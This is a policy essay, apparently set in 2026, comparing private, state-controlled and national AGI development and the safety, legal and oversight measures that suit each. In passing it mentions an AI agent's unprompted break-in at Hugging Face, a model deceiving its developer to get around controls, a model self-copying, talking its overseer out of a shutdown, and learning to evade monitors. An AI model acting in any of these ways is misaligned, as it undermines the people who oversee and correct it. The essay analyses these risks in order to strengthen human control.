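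Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that if a project hides its progress, only a small group of insiders can work on controlling its AI. They would be short of time and under pressure from their leaders, and most of the world's experts couldn't check their reasoning. A handful of people would also decide what the AI is for, without Congress, the courts or the public knowing that the decision was being made.

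Kokotajlo once accepted the usual argument for secrecy, that openness would make rivals race harder, but he came to think they would race as hard as they could anyway. He also expects Chinese intelligence to find out about a secret project, so secrecy would mainly keep it hidden from Americans. Soviet spies likewise knew about the Manhattan Project's work on the bomb before American voters did.

His argument applies to companies too. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months, and no federal law requires it to tell anyone. A state project could also enforce secrecy by sending people to prison for disclosing its work.

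A state project wouldn't have to keep everything secret, however. Like any AGI developer, it would have to protect the weights and the most important training methods, but the government could publish the project's budget, the rules its AI has to follow and the results of most safety tests. NASA ran the Apollo program in public, even though it was racing the Soviet Union. Belfield suggests sharing redacted risk assessments with adversaries to reassure them. He also points out that secrecy can make a race worse. It contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed they had fallen behind the Soviet Union and few people could check.

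A project meant to beat China would probably classify far more than it needed to. The administration has already classified its benchmarking of companies' models, which is much less sensitive than building one. Officials would be right to hide how a model designs a weapon, but they could also cover up its escape from a test, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they were doing.

### Two designs in between

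Bostrom would leave AGI with companies but spread their ownership around the world. Under his "open global investment" model, foreign citizens and governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, impose special taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make that promise more credible, a company could place some of its data centers abroad. It could also give cryptographic keys to a group of countries, so that its chips would stop working if enough of them withheld their approval.

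Bostrom hopes this would create a "dual veto", in which the company could refuse to build or sell something the government wanted, and the government could forbid something the company wanted. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5. Neither side could do entirely as it liked, although Anthropic suffered serious consequences for its refusal.

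He also claims that the model would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and calculates 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. But these figures measure the distribution of profits more than the distribution of control. Anthropic's many small shareholders, for example, can't outvote its founders.

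The main objection to the dual veto is that the government's veto would be much stronger than the company's when it mattered most. Bostrom admits that an AGI company with enormous profits and few employees would be tempting to seize. He also expects very rapid progress to require unusually close ties between company and government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. The company would then find it hard to rely on the government's promise not to seize it. The dual veto also offers no protection if both sides want the same thing. A president who wants to beat China and a chief executive who wants to beat a competitor could both approve a reckless training run.

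Belfield's allied public–private partnership would bring in other governments instead of foreign shareholders. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. A national project does better than a private one on legitimacy, security and safety, but worse on racing, peace, misuse and feasibility. The allied partnership comes first on five of the seven, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't expect them to settle the debate.

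Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and American allies share the cost in return for limited access. Allies could also contribute technology, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips and TSMC makes the chips. Belfield also thinks that a project with several governments and companies would have to discuss the evidence before taking a large risk, because partners could withdraw. China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president would find it hard to recruit so many partners to a secret plan. He acknowledges that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

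The main objection to this design is that making it safer would require the United States to share control, which it has little wish to do. Belfield thinks equal votes could cause gridlock or let other countries outvote Washington, so he expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult its allies. The allies' only real power would then be the threat to leave. But the data centers would be on American soil under American guards, and an ally that left couldn't take the chips with it. It could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, which is a serious threat, but a weaker one because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defense.

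Adding partners would also give spies more opportunities. Klaus Fuchs, who may have been the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that American agencies would run the project's security.

### What would change their minds

Neither Davidson and Hadshar nor a reader persuaded by the urn argument wants unregulated competition or an unaccountable state monopoly. They disagree about several facts, some of which researchers and governments could investigate before anyone merges the laboratories.

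The answer may depend most on how likely AI is to escape human control. If researchers repeatedly found that ordinary training produced models that sought power and hid it, the argument for having fewer projects would become much stronger. If models kept misbehaving in crude ways that developers could detect and correct, the fear of concentrated power should count for more. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious harm without being told to, but this still falls short of scheming against their developers.

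People also disagree about whether a government can slow several companies at once. If Congress passes the law that Hashim expects in 2027, the first time the government blocks a release will be a good test. A merger would be much less appealing if the company complied and its competitors accepted the same rule. It would be more appealing if companies won exemptions by citing their competitors, or if the regulator took so long to assess a model that a better one had already replaced it.

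Security is the easiest question to test. Government hackers could attack a company's data center and a national laboratory under the same rules and report the results to Congress. If, after a year of federal help, the company held out about as well as the laboratory, Davidson and Hadshar would be right that several projects can be secure enough.

China's reaction is harder to test because only a merger would test it fully, though smaller steps would give some evidence. If Washington reserved a large share of the country's chips for government work and Beijing did nothing similar, that would weaken the claim that centralization speeds China up. Katzke and Futerman would have to reconsider if China refused inspections even after the United States had offered to stop, because they assume in their game that both sides would rather hold back.

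There may be no good test of whether a state project would respect limits on its power. The project could obey every rule for years and stop once it had an AI that nobody could resist. The closest thing to advance evidence would be the law that created it. If that law let people outside the executive branch inspect the models and shut off the chips without the president's permission, Davidson and Hadshar would have a concrete plan to judge.

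## Which safety measures depend on who builds the system

Most existing safety rules for frontier AI assume that a company builds it. State laws regulate businesses, and developers' own safety policies are promises that customers, staff and the public can hold them to. If a government took over development, some of these measures would continue almost unchanged, while others would lose the people who enforce them.

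A robust measure is useful under any institutional form, while a form-specific measure is useful only or mainly under one. The table compares eight measures under three forms. In the middle form, companies stay private but the government can veto releases and classify some of their work. Each cell in the columns for these forms lists who would have the authority, then who would see the information.

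| Measure | Private companies | Companies under heavy state control | One national project | Does it survive the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company; the public | The company and a regulator; mostly the regulator | Project leaders; cleared staff | The tests do, but the public promise doesn't |
| Mandatory outside audit | State governments; the auditor, with a redacted report for everyone else | A federal regulator; cleared auditors | An inspector general; officials and some members of Congress | Only if Congress creates a new auditor |
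| Liability | Courts; victims and their lawyers | Courts, within limits; less of the evidence | Congress, mostly; whoever it allows | Mostly not |
| Incident reporting | State agencies and the EU; those agencies | A federal agency; that agency | Project leaders; the president and a safety board | Yes, but outsiders may never hear |
| Whistleblower protection | State agencies and courts; regulators, sometimes the press | Federal agencies and courts; cleared officials | Federal agencies; inspectors and some members of Congress | Partly |
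| Security of model weights | The company; its security staff | The company and intelligence agencies; both | The state; cleared staff | Yes, and it probably improves |
| Alignment research | Companies and outside researchers; anyone, if they publish | The same people, with some government review; fewer readers | Project leaders; cleared staff | The methods do, but publication may not |
| Verification of international agreements | Governments, with the companies' help; inspectors | Governments; inspectors | Governments; inspectors | Yes |

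### A pledge the company can drop

In a safety framework, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an early version of it implied a commitment to pause if models improved faster than the evidence that they were safe. By October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

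In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had a serious reason to give up its pledge to stop, since a company that stops alone may be overtaken. But the pledge mattered most in a close race, which is where Anthropic gave it up. A company can still stop without having promised to, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed its next big training run, but that decision depended on its leaders' judgment at the time.

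Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a national project would have an advantage because it could set a single list of danger thresholds without worrying that a domestic competitor with weaker ones would overtake it. This is true of domestic competition, but the project's leaders could still use China as an excuse, just as companies use each other.

### What Illinois and New York require

State laws make some of these promises compulsory. Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the act requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and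 its fee can't depend on the result. The company then publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends it to state officials.

Under SB 315, the company still writes the framework. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. If the framework rules had applied in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to publish its new policy and justify the change within 30 days. But it could have dropped the pledge anyway, and the auditor would have checked its conduct against the weaker version.

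The fines are also small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

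New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced much of its text with language from California's law but kept several of its own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the act takes effect in January 2027. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

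A short reporting deadline is useful only if the law covers the right incidents. Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours, but most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

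Incident reporting also depends on the developer understanding what it has seen. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. The Illinois deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred, so it might not have required OpenAI to report anything in May.

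These laws may not last even if companies build frontier AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to assess whether state AI laws conflict with federal aims, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the order gives the Federal Trade Commission a role in challenging the state laws.

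### Would state laws bind a federal project?

Illinois's law wouldn't apply to a model that federal employees built themselves. The law defines a developer as a "person", which it limits to individuals and nongovernmental organizations. Even without this definition, the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations.

It is less clear how the law applies to contractors. If the Pentagon hired OpenAI to train a secret model, OpenAI would still be a private company with enough revenue to fall under the law. But the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The framework, the audit and two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on that definition (the other two depend on whether someone died or was hurt), so OpenAI could argue that much of the secret work was exempt. A court would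 have to decide whether training a model for the government counts as the government's own activity.

The Supreme Court has sometimes let states regulate federal contractors. In 1956 it ruled that Arkansas couldn't require a state license from a company building on an Air Force base. In 1990 it let North Dakota require companies that sold liquor to military bases to report their sales. A state rule that only requires a report therefore has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that requires permission. But federal law overrides state law, and a company would break federal law if its report contained classified information.

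Illinois lets companies redact national security information from what they publish, so the public might learn little about a secret model. The law entitles the auditor to the unredacted versions. But a private auditor would need a federal security clearance to read anything classified, and Illinois can't grant one.

New York's act also has a geographical limit. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It would not cover a secret project that developed and used its model only in New Mexico.

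Congress could solve most of these problems by writing audit and reporting duties into the law that funds a project. If Congress relied on the state laws instead, a national project would begin with almost no outside oversight.

### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful where no regulator has written a rule, because courts can award damages and make the company hand over internal documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which a state senator introduced in February, would limit this threat by protecting AI developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol and a transparency report, or meet that requirement another way, such as through an agreement with a federal agency. A company could then reduce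 its legal risk by working more closely with the government.

Since 1988, military contractors have been able to avoid liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about. A court might not extend this protection to frontier models, since nobody can specify their behavior precisely.

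People harmed by a government AI project would have a much weaker legal case than people harmed by a company's. In 1947, fertilizer made under a federal program exploded aboard a ship in Texas City, killing more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government wasn't liable, because officials had used their judgment in planning the program. Congress eventually passed a special law to compensate victims. A decision to train or release a dangerous model would probably count as the same kind of judgment. The government could also withhold the evidence as a state secret.

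Whistleblowers would keep some protection in a national project. Federal law protects many contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI researcher might struggle to meet this test because experts disagree so much about how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

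She also wants a formal way for staff to dispute a decision, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. Three people review the complaint, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the complaint, and can appeal the outcome. This works in a secret project because the dispute stays inside the project. But an employee who lost the appeal could go to prison for taking classified evidence to a newspaper, whereas someone at a private company would mostly risk being fired and sued.

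### Seven features for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most detailed attempt to replace these outside checks with internal ones. Hastings-Woodhouse based it on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed, so the paper is better evidence that its ideas are workable than that experts agree on them.

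She takes no position on whether a national project is likely or desirable. If one happens, she thinks it should keep assessing how hard AI is to control, stay willing to abandon the race, and plan early for what happens after AGI. Her seven features are meant to serve these priorities:

- **Reporting:** Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in training compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a danger list.
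- **Pauses:** Staff and leaders can both stop training.
- **A board:** Independent experts approve the riskiest steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division:** Analysts track China's progress and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and a coup from inside the project.
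- **A verification project:** Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty.
- **A plan for automated research:** The board limits how much AI can speed up AI development, so that people can keep checking the work.

Emergency reports would use a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average reporting delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Risk estimates would come from a team that doesn't manage the risks, because people who want to continue development have a reason to understate the danger. The geopolitics division would also be separate from the developers, because they could exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster.

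### The board and the emergency stop

Congress would create the AGI board, with civilian leaders and members who are experts on catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department has to respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

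The AGI board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of compute, and whether staff could use a finished model for certain kinds of research. It would stay out of military strategy and diplomacy, which limits its power, but these matters would be hard to separate from safety. For example, a president could say that a risky training run was necessary to keep up with China, and the board would have to judge the run's safety without judging that claim.

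Before each major stage, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The stages are the start of training, the move from pre-training to later training, the first internal use, and any expansion of the model's access to systems or data. Approval would require a supermajority, so with five members and a two-thirds rule, any two could block the next step.

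Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking a designated person to shut it down. That person would avoid contact with the model so that it couldn't talk them out of stopping. The employee who requested the stop might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams took the danger seriously, the case would reach the board within several more hours, and the board would decide when to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line.

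A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse the power to order a pause. She suggests limiting the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Allowing staff only to request a pause would protect better against sabotage, but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

The president could also order an immediate halt. The president or people at lower levels could therefore stop the work easily, but resuming it would require the board's approval. This design works well when a president wants to be careful, but runs into difficulty if the board says no and the president wants to continue.

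Hastings-Woodhouse's standard makes this conflict more likely because researchers may be unable to meet it. She doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects long pauses. A president who had promised to beat China might have to explain why five experts had stopped the project for a year.

The president could get around them by leaving seats empty, nominating loyalists or trying to fire members. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. That year the Supreme Court also let him keep members of several other independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. Congress couldn't put the board under its own control, because the Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove can't carry out executive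 functions.

Congress controls the money, so it could forbid spending on any training run that the board hadn't approved. It could also bar the board from approving anything without enough members, so that the president couldn't disable the board by leaving it empty. A president could still ignore the spending law, and the Justice Department, which answers to him, might not prosecute the officials who helped. A court order could also come too late if the training run lasted only a few months.

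The strongest enforcement would be technical. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses chips that need a license to operate as a way to enforce international agreements, but the same idea could protect the board. If its members held the keys, the chips would stop when their license expired, and a president couldn't restart them by firing someone. He might still take the keys by force or find other chips, but either would be much more visible than signing a dismissal letter, and the engineers would know they were helping him break the law.

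Whether a government or a company builds the system, someone should test the ability to stop it before an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the authority to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They want developers and public bodies to name the person who can stop a system, and to let independent observers watch a test. They would also classify the contents of decision records but not the fact that the records exist. A national project could do all of this without revealing how its model works.

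### What carries over

Protecting the model weights would be useful under any of the three arrangements. A company and a national project both need to control who can copy a model and to watch for an AI that tries to copy itself. Security work done for a company before a national project began would still be useful, because the project would probably inherit the company's data centers and engineers.

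Most alignment methods would also work in a government project. A technique for detecting lies doesn't depend on who owns the model. But researchers might no longer be able to publish it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should share alignment methods even with their adversaries, because a rival that used them would be less likely to lose control of its AI, which would make everyone safer. The post also points out that many proposals to pause AI development cover companies but not state programs.

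The post's claim that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically" is too strong. Training models on human feedback made them better behaved but also much more useful, and an army might deploy an AI agent only if it could control the agent. The post acknowledges that some methods improve both safety and performance, and suggests removing the most sensitive details before publication. The case for sharing is strongest for safety tests and monitoring tools, although a model might learn to evade a monitor if it could read how the monitor worked.

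Verification of international agreements depends least on who builds the system, because inspectors mostly need to know where the chips are and how they are used. A data center leaves no physical trace of which model it trained, unlike a nuclear weapons program, which inspectors can detect by measuring enriched uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants engineers to build controls into the chips. She cites an estimate that good prototypes of one flexible design would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

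She would put this work in a national laboratory, outside the secret AGI project, so that its staff could have lighter clearances and work with foreigners. Rivals have collaborated before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions.

### About 400 questions in four scenarios

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher organized a research agenda around how governments might respond to advanced AI. Both work on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to lead to human extinction by default. They list about 400 questions, mostly under four scenarios, and rate each scenario for four dangers.

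| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule | A question that matters mainly here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | How could controls on chips sustain a long ban on dangerous AI? |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | How could the project bring in other developers? |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium | How can companies race less without heavy government involvement? |
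| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Can countries keep sabotaging each other as their defenses improve? |

In the sabotage scenario, the United States and China each threaten to disrupt the other's AI projects, so neither dares to move far ahead. The ratings are subjective and reflect MIRI's belief that alignment is very hard. Someone who thought alignment was easy would rate the national project much better on loss of control.

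Some questions matter in several scenarios. Everyone needs to know how much compute a dangerous model requires, because that determines how many developers there could be and whether anyone could monitor them. In most scenarios, researchers also need better forecasts of what models will be able to do. Companies need a safety plan as much as governments do, one that would either produce a well-controlled AI or reveal in time that the project was too dangerous.

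Security is useful in all four scenarios, but the right amount differs. A national project would want to keep every foreign spy out. The threat of sabotage works only if security is good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for China and the United States to watch and disrupt each other's work. Under such a threat, the strongest security could make an attack more likely, as Katzke and Futerman also warn. So security against criminals is a more robust measure than security against the most capable states.

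The scenarios also mix who builds AI with what countries do about it. Countries could threaten to sabotage either a company's data center or a government's. Soft nationalization doesn't get its own scenario, although Barnett and Scher say many of their questions about a national project also apply to weaker forms of state involvement. They expect the future to combine their scenarios, so the questions are more useful than the scenarios themselves.

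### How researchers' work would change

Barnett and Scher also say who is best placed to answer some of the questions. Developers know how well they protect their model weights, while the US government can better track secret Chinese data centers. Outside researchers can study public information, such as chip production and historical precedents. If the government took over development, it would know most of what only companies know now, and outsiders would have to ask the government instead.

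A researcher inside a national project would need a security clearance, and the United States generally gives clearances only to citizens. This would exclude many of the people who now work on alignment, at least from the most sensitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks many or even most laboratory employees might join the project, which would leave few independent experts to sit on its board. She suggests recruiting board members from nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Their staff would also need clearances to read the evidence themselves.

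Companies keep some results secret, but a former employee can often discuss general ideas. Someone who has worked with highly classified information may have to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their life. A researcher who wants every developer to have a method would therefore have a strong reason to publish it before joining a classified project.

**Access to models.** Outsiders currently test released models as customers, and some developers give evaluators early access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A national project might end both customer and evaluator access. Researchers could still use older or openly available models, but results from those might not hold for a much more capable model. Outsiders could also lose access if a company were under heavy state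 control and the government classified its best model.

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a company's model can tell the company, its customers, a state regulator or the press. In a national project, the same finding would go to project leaders, the board, an inspector general and perhaps a few members of Congress. Most of them couldn't repeat the experiment, so the researcher would have to explain what went wrong and what decision it should change. Barnett and Scher already see a need for written explanations of this kind, because experts understand many of these issues much better than officials do.

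## Committing to one scenario or hedging across several

People who work on AI safety have to spend their time and money before anyone knows who will build AGI. They can commit to preparing for the scenario they think is most likely or best, or they can hedge. They can hedge with robust measures, which help whoever builds AGI, or with a portfolio that divides effort among measures suited to different scenarios.

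### Measures that help either way

Forethought is too unsure about a merger to push for or against one, so it recommends improving both outcomes. Some of this work would help whatever happens, and the rest would remove the worst feature of one outcome. If there is a single project, for example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, so that outsiders still got advanced AI. The law could also forbid the project from paying for advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Nobody needs such rules while several companies compete, but drafting them takes little work, and a government in a hurry would probably use whatever draft already existed.

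*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, offers a more detailed plan for governments. It recommends that they avoid heavy rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. The plan rests on four assumptions. First, AI might change the world within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, it will have military uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree. Fourth, building the capacity for oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the AI exists to start.

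The plan is radical mainly in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because so much is at stake. They are much more careful about slowing innovation. They would start with reports to a federal agency, protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that don't involve lawbreaking, government tests of models, security standards and better hiring. They point out that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months.

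They also want rules that officials can update. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind it. Had SB 1047 become law, changing its threshold would have taken another law. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a larger bill. Congress hadn't passed any rules of its own to replace the state laws.

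Winter and Bullock think this preparation would be useful in very different futures. If Aschenbrenner is right and the government suddenly starts a national project, good information and qualified staff will help it run the project better. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wants to avoid secret, centralized development by speeding up technologies that favor defense. A prepared government would help that approach too, because it would have alternatives to taking over in a panic. Bullock (2026) adds that his institute also chooses projects that would be useful in different futures.

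The cheap measures are easy to support, but postponing the heavy ones risks leaving Congress too little time to use the capacity it has built. Congress could reduce this risk by passing conditional rules now, such as requiring a developer to stop a training run if its model can break into well-defended networks. Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules only as one way to make regulation flexible, but they seem essential to a plan that postpones regulation.

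A strategy can also solve one problem and make another worse. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the Senate a list, drawn from a RAND paper, for judging how well the Pentagon's strategy deals with AGI:

- AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
- It might shift the balance of power toward the countries that adopt it best, even if they weren't the first to build it.
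- It might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own, against its developers' intentions.
- The race to build it might lead to war before anyone succeeds.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports that Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems could worsen another. For example, a single national project might keep AGI away from amateur weapon makers but make war more likely if China saw the project as preparation for an attack. A government that planned only for the amateurs would overlook the risk of war.

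Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open. They want defenses against enemies' AI weapons and an AI industry that can withstand shocks. They don't offer the strategy as a way to win the AGI race or slow it down.

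European planners have reached similar conclusions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives officials several possible futures to test policies against, and one of the main uncertainties is how far a few companies and countries will dominate frontier development. CFG's *AI preparedness*, which covers European policy, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because governments can't carry out its other recommendations without that expertise. Winter and Bullock also consider hiring the most important part of building capacity. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

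### Would a capable government be more likely to take over?

A government that can regulate AI well may also be able to seize it more easily. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies might use new powers too early or unwisely, and they rely on elected politicians to restrain those agencies. They also argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic.

The Fable 5 order gives them some support. If the Commerce Department had had better information and a narrower power than export control, it might have told Anthropic to fix the problem without affecting its customers. But in that case the government wanted safer models. A president who wanted to command AGI for his own purposes would also benefit from having expert staff and detailed records already in place.

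### The case for committing

People who hedge can end up with a small part of several plans and no complete one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not as a prediction.

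The parts of this plan depend on one another. The two countries would locate nearly all existing AI chips (the group estimates 98.5%), move them to data centers that both could inspect, and monitor how the companies there used them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Half the effort on work like this can produce much less than half the benefit, because locating the chips would achieve little without the ability to monitor them.

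People also get better at a job they keep doing. Designing safety rules for a classified project takes a security clearance, contacts in the Pentagon and a good knowledge of how it buys things. Drafting state laws on audits doesn't require these, but you have to know the legislators and understand the companies' business. An organization with ten employees probably can't do both well.

An organization also needs its audience to trust it. Generals will be more open with an adviser who wants their project to succeed than with one who recently asked Congress to ban it. But if a protest group drafts safety rules for a national project while campaigning against it, the group's supporters may think it has given up.

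Committing to a preferred scenario can make it more likely. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready. Aschenbrenner's essays may have had this effect, although the U.S.-China Commission might have made its recommendation without them. Alexander also criticizes people who propose regulating a little more or reacting to events as they arise. He thinks they need to know what they are aiming for, and that hardly anyone can describe what success would look like.

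That last criticism applies more to a weak hedge than to a good one. Winter and Bullock give a detailed list of actions but no destination, and a government with excellent information could still drift. But committing to a destination requires a good reason to think it is better than the alternatives. Alexander has one, because he thinks an uncontrolled race would probably end in oligarchy or extinction. People choosing between a national project and several well-regulated companies have much weaker reasons for preferring either.

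Organizations that commit to one scenario may also be wrong about what is achievable. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt his plan. An organization that had based its whole strategy on his first estimate would have had to reconsider within months.

### Specialists in a mixed field

Focus, skill and trust are good reasons for one organization to specialize. They give no reason for every organization to choose the same specialty.

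Suppose ten organizations of equal size want to put 30% of their combined effort into preparing for a national project. Three could work on it full time while the other seven worked on private companies, which would hedge the field and let each organization keep the advantages of focus. If each organization instead assigned 30% of its staff to the national project scenario, the field would have ten small teams that the Pentagon had little reason to trust. If all ten prepared only for private development because it was likelier, none would be ready to advise the government if it later decided to start a national project.

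Nobody assigns these roles, so each organization has to look at what the others are doing and work out where one more team would help most. That could easily be the less likely scenario, if almost everyone else has ignored it. Large funders are in the best position to hedge, because they can see many organizations' plans and pay for what is missing. They should also accept that some of the specialists they fund will have prepared for the wrong scenario. If funders punish those organizations, everyone will choose to prepare for the most likely one.

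A government can't rely on this division of labor. The United States has only one government, and if it prepares for the wrong scenario, no other can take over. Winter and Bullock's advice is therefore much better for the US government than for a small research group.

### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts scenarios by how seriously governments and companies take the danger. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, describes four plans under labels the group was already using internally.

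| Plan | Who takes the danger seriously | What happens | Who would probably build AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China | An international agreement slows development, and each side checks the other | Existing companies in several countries, under joint state control |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | The United States builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on automated alignment research | One national project, or several projects that the state coordinates |
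| C | One or more leading companies, to some extent | Companies gather compute and power to get ahead, then use the lead to work on alignment | One or a few companies |
| D | A handful of employees | Companies race to superintelligence with very little oversight | Several companies |

Marsh ranks Plan A well above Plan B, and B above C and D. He appears to mean that Plan A would at least halve the risk that an AI, or a small group of people using it, seizes control. But he also thinks C or D is the most likely and A the least likely.

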